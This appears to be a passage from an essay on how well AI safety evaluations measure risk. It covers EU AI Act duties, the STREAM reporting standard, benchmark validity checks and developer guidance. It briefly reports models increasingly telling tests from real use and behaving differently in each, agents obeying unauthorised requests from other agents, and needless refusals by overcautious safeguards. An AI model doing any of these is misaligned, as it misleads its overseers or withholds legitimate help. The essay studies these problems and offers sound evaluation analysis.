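Companies chose their own thresholds in all these cases, but European law now imposes some duties. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, test them against attacks, and assess and reduce the risks they find. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

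A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under the code, evaluations should be internally valid, externally valid (meaning that results hold outside the test) and reproducible. Elicitation should also match what people trying to misuse the model could realistically achieve.

These are the right demands, but evaluators often can't meet them yet. The review by Bean and colleagues found that benchmark designers rarely compare their results with real use. A company could use the best available method, document it carefully and still not know whether its model is dangerous. Regulators will have to decide whether using the best available method is enough. If they accept it, companies can comply with weak tests, but if they insist on justified assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, many current safety claims would fail.

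Weak measurement does little to undermine the law's basic structure. The law covers a model mainly because of the computing power used to train it, which doesn't depend on any benchmark, and the duty to reduce risks applies whatever the model's scores. Weak measurement would become a problem if a regulator treated a completed evaluation as proof of safety.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Regulators who accept this would give more weight to monitoring and incident reports after release, both of which the AI Act also requires for the riskiest models.

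### When tests overstate the danger

Inaccurate tests can also lead companies to adopt safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent. In the earlier example, delaying a release costs $1 million and prevents $50 million of harm if the model is dangerous. Suppose the true chance of danger is 1%, but the company believes it is 5% because of a faulty test. The company spends $1 million to prevent an expected $500,000 of harm, a net loss of $500,000. If the true chance is 5% but the company believes it is 1%, it saves $1 million but accepts an expected $2.5 million of harm, a net loss of $1.5 million. Three false alarms therefore cost as much as one missed warning, and a test that consistently overstates danger can raise a false alarm with each new model.

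Such errors are most likely in biology. Models beat experts on written tests well before anyone showed that they could help beginners much in a laboratory. But the companies responded by adding filters and security and still released their models, so most users lost little. These measures mainly hindered researchers whose legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones. A government ban on the same models would have done much more harm, and justifying it would have required much better measurement.

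The evidence of danger is stronger in cybersecurity, but safeguards there also do more harm, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. While defenders wait for access to a model's full abilities, they can't use them to find and fix flaws that an attacker with another model might discover first. Capability tests don't measure how many attacks the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra prevented or how many repairs they delayed, so they can't show whether the restrictions were justified.

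Precautionary safeguards are also hard to remove, because a company that waits until it can "rule out" danger may keep a filter forever. It could avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would be enough to relax the filter. For example, it might promise to relax its biology filters if a large trial showed, with 95% confidence, that the model raised beginners' completion rate by less than two percentage points. Outsiders could then debate whether two points is the right limit, and the company would have a reason to pay for the trial.

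## Whether standards and checklists are changing practice

Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and a government agency have published at least half a dozen checklists and standards for AI evaluations. If evaluators follow them, measurement methods could catch up even if few researchers switch from building tests to validating them. Some companies have begun to test differently. But published scores rate company reports against only one of these standards, and those reports came out before it did, so the scores can't show whether the standard had any effect.

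### Eight recommendations applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues ended their review with eight recommendations for benchmark designers. They showed how the recommendations work by applying them to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from 2021.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's designers did | What the reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Described the problems and said their difficulty came from reading comprehension and logical reasoning | Measure how much each skill matters |
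| Measure nothing else | Gave their own model a calculator | Build the arithmetic into the scoring |
| Choose representative questions | Gave question writers varied starting points and had people check the results | Reword questions to see whether the answers change |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote the questions from scratch | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | No marker or reserved questions | Both |
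| Compare models statistically | Used a large set, repeated the runs and reported how much scores varied | Nothing |
| Analyse errors | No analysis | Sort the wrong answers by type |
| Justify the test's validity | Explained how the set improved on earlier ones | Explain how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

The arithmetic recommendation would apply to the problem of the baker who fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 30 and divides the rest among 3 neighbours. A model could answer with the expression (4 × 12 − 30) / 3, and the scoring program would calculate the result. A multiplication error would then not count against the model's reasoning, and every model would get the same help with arithmetic.

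The baker problem also shows what an error analysis can find. A model that answers 16 has probably forgotten to subtract the rolls the baker sold, which is a mistake in reading or reasoning. A model that answers 4 may have understood the problem but miscalculated 4 times 12 as 42. If most wrong answers were like the second, the benchmark would be measuring arithmetic more than reasoning.

Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions, or close copies, in training. Benchmark designers can put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. They can also hold back some questions and check whether models do worse on those than on the published ones. When researchers tested models on new questions similar to those in the math benchmark GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, probably because the models had seen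 the originals.

Despite these gaps, the reviewers consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics. Its designers had followed much of the advice four years before the checklist existed, and others later added an error analysis and a contamination test. The example shows that the recommendations are practical, but not that a checklist leads people to follow them. Bean and colleagues want designers to publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any item they skipped. Counting those appendices in new papers would measure adoption, but no one appears to have done this.

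### What one STREAM entry contains

Companies often keep their tests for chemical and biological dangers private, so outsiders depend on what the companies report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for describing such tests. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting it partly. Usually no more than 23 criteria apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by a model.

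The table shows a shortened entry for an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting. The threat, the 60% limit and the number of questions come from examples in STREAM, and the other details are made up.

| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The concern is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 that wants to make a dangerous pathogen. Before the test, the company registered that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model can't give expert laboratory advice. The entry includes a typical question and answer, with dangerous details removed. |
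| Construction and scoring | Virologists wrote 48 short-answer questions, and a second group checked the answers. A named model did the grading and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample. |
| Elicitation | The company tested an exact model version that it had trained not to refuse. The entry lists the prompts, tools and token limit. |
| Results | The model got 25 of 48 questions right, or 52%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 66%. Without web search it got 21. |
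| Human baseline | Forty undergraduates had four hours, web access and a bonus for correct answers. They averaged 60%. |
| Interpretation | The company concludes that the model lacks the ability. It says what result would change its mind, predicts the next model's score, and notes that staff had two weeks to review the results and one adviser disagreed. |

A reader of this entry could dispute the company's conclusion. The interval extends above 60%, so the model might outperform the undergraduates on a wider set of questions. The test is too small to settle this, but the entry could still earn full marks because STREAM covers only how well a company describes its tests. If the report said only "52%, below our threshold", the reader could not notice the problem.

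Partial credit is much easier to get. For the 60% limit, a company earns half a point by saying whether a score could be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability. To earn the full point, it must give the actual scores, justify them and say whether it chose them before running the test. A company can leave out sensitive details without losing points if an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen them and confirms this in the report.

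### Guidance from NIST, EvalEval and the developers

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models on any subject. It covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the evaluator's purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results.

Scores from developers, public rankings and academic papers come in incompatible formats, often without the settings that produced them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, provides a common format and a shared database through its *Every Eval Ever* project. If enough people contribute results, a researcher could check whether two benchmarks rank models alike without paying to run either one. But the database can't supply settings that the original testers never recorded.

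Developers have issued guidance too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises on designing outside tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers how to design, run and report tests of a model's tendency to cause harm. Anthropic writes that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". The guide distinguishes these tests from tests of specific capabilities, so its advice complements STREAM's criteria for biology benchmarks.

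According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic's first three steps are to define the target before testing, check AI graders against human judgement and report uncertainty. The company also wants developers to count both harmful answers and needless refusals, because a model that declined every question about suicide would fail people who need help.

Anthropic also recommends simulated conversations in which one model plays the user. Business Standard describes an example in which the user gradually disguises a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, so Anthropic judges the whole conversation and fails the model if any reply is inappropriate.

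Testing whole conversations is more realistic than testing single messages, but the score then depends on the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn would fail about 10% of five-turn conversations and 18% of ten-turn ones. Two developers' scores are therefore comparable only if their tests use conversations of the same length.

Academic critics had already made most of these points. Anthropic's guidance shows that at least one leading developer now accepts them, though it doesn't show how consistently the company follows its own advice.

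### What company reports left out before STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) come closest to measuring reporting practice. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scores three company reports from spring 2025, before STREAM came out.

| Model | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
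| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, a full description of its elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

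These omissions could mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which looks like no progress. SecureBio later used a harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models, as it did when it changed the format of ProtocolQA.

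Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test.

All three scorers had helped write the standard, so they weren't independent judges of it. But two of them usually scored each test separately, the group settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. The scorers chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so typical reports in early 2025 were probably worse.

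Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on later reports, or scored new benchmarks before and after Bean and colleagues published their checklist. The exercise therefore provides only a baseline for company reports. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to STREAM, because the European code of practice appeared in the same summer and also calls for better evaluations. A follow-up study could separate the two influences by checking whether reports improved most on details that only STREAM requires, such as an example question.

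### Signs of change since then

Recent company reports are mixed on one of STREAM's most important criteria, explaining how a test result bears on the conclusion. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 at least marks which tests inform its risk levels. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's second biology threshold, but he could not tell from Anthropic's report what score would have counted as reaching it.

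OpenAI has also begun checking whether its tests predict behaviour in real use, which most of the benchmark papers in the Oxford review had not done. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one test also tended to do better in real use. The test was less accurate at predicting how often a model misbehaves than at predicting which model behaves better, because models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI had expected the opposite. This is good evidence for one kind of test at one company, which was judging its own work.

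Outside evaluators are getting more access as well. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio. Staff at both organisations helped write STREAM, so they know which details readers need. With this access, they could also judge the quality of the tests, which they couldn't do from a reporting standard alone.

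Readers can already use published outside estimates to challenge developers' decisions. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. thezvi used the estimate to challenge Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for autonomous capabilities. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but he thought the two models were close enough for his objection to hold.

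Funding may change practice more than advice does. Anthropic is offering $5 million for research on how AI affects its users' wellbeing, and its guide for applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, says they should define the construct, compare automated graders with human experts and check simulated users against real ones where possible. The guide also suggests at least 1,000 items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. Under the assumptions Miller used to recommend 1,000 questions, a test with 100 could reliably detect only differences of about nine points. That would be enough to find a serious weakness but not to rank two similar models.

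A checklist can also spread when it is required. Machine-learning conferences widely adopted a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019, and the STREAM paper calls it perhaps the most successful standard of its kind. Conferences could require authors to complete it, but most of the newer evaluation standards are still voluntary, and a company can publish its report without following them.

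### The cost of checking a test

Much of what STREAM requires would take a company little effort. The standard's creators wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, since the testers already had the information. But if nobody measured how people do on a test, better reporting can only show that the data is missing, and someone still has to collect it.

Some of that work is cheap. Desai and colleagues' comparison of 56 benchmarks took about 1,050 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), or five and a half days on a machine with eight chips. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, it would cost about $3,150, or less than $60 per benchmark, plus staff time and fees for commercial models. A research group that can afford to build a benchmark can probably afford a check like this.

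Checks that depend on expert judgement take longer. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues, who had built a mental-health benchmark, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He held training sessions and group discussions with them, followed by several rounds of labelling. Real-world trials are even more expensive, as the $1.9 million laboratory study shows. In a month, a researcher could compare rankings or audit some questions, but could not run a trial like that.

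### A new test or an old one

The best argument for spending that month on an old test is that people already use it. About 1 in 28 of the safety benchmarks in the catalogue of 195 became popular. If new ones had the same chance, most would influence very few decisions, however well designed. A researcher who checks a popular test can be confident that someone will care about the answer. For example, two recent model releases used BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark, so evidence that it partly measures reasoning bears directly on claims that developers are making now.

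Checking a test can also improve later ones. The finding that question format affects rankings is useful to anyone designing a bias benchmark, even after BBQ is no longer used.

However, some risks have no existing test to validate. OpenAI now tests whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, a problem that rarely arose when most models were used alone in a chat window. Researchers would learn little about it from a careful study of an old refusal benchmark. A rough new test might reveal the problem in time to prevent harm, and one clear failure would be informative even before anyone had validated the test.

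Defenders of new tests can add that validation doesn't last. Many widely used benchmarks are saturated within two years, so a researcher might spend months validating a test that every leading model soon scores 95% on. OpenAI also warns that a simulation that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so evaluators have to keep checking whether the simulation's results predict real behaviour.

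Saturation is a strong argument against slow studies of nearly saturated tests, but a weaker one against validation in general. A saturated test sometimes needs only a harder format. The virology test could not separate o1 from o3 when the models had to choose one answer, but it did when they had to choose all the correct ones. SecureBio didn't need a new subject or theory to get that result. A quick check is also more useful when a test has a short life, because it can finish while people are still using the scores.

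Researchers could save some effort by announcing when a benchmark should no longer be used. Software developers do this for old versions of their software, but Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have no comparable system. People keep citing them after the conditions that made them valid have changed. A notice that leading models have saturated a test, or that its answers have leaked, might take an afternoon to write and would stop others from validating or reporting it needlessly.

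Most researchers would probably do more good by spending the next month on an existing test that developers or regulators rely on and that still separates current models. The main exception is when no usable test covers a serious risk. Even then, a researcher building a new test could use the last week to have experts grade a sample of answers and to try the test on models known to behave well or badly. It is better to find out that the test can't tell those models apart before a company puts the score in a safety report.
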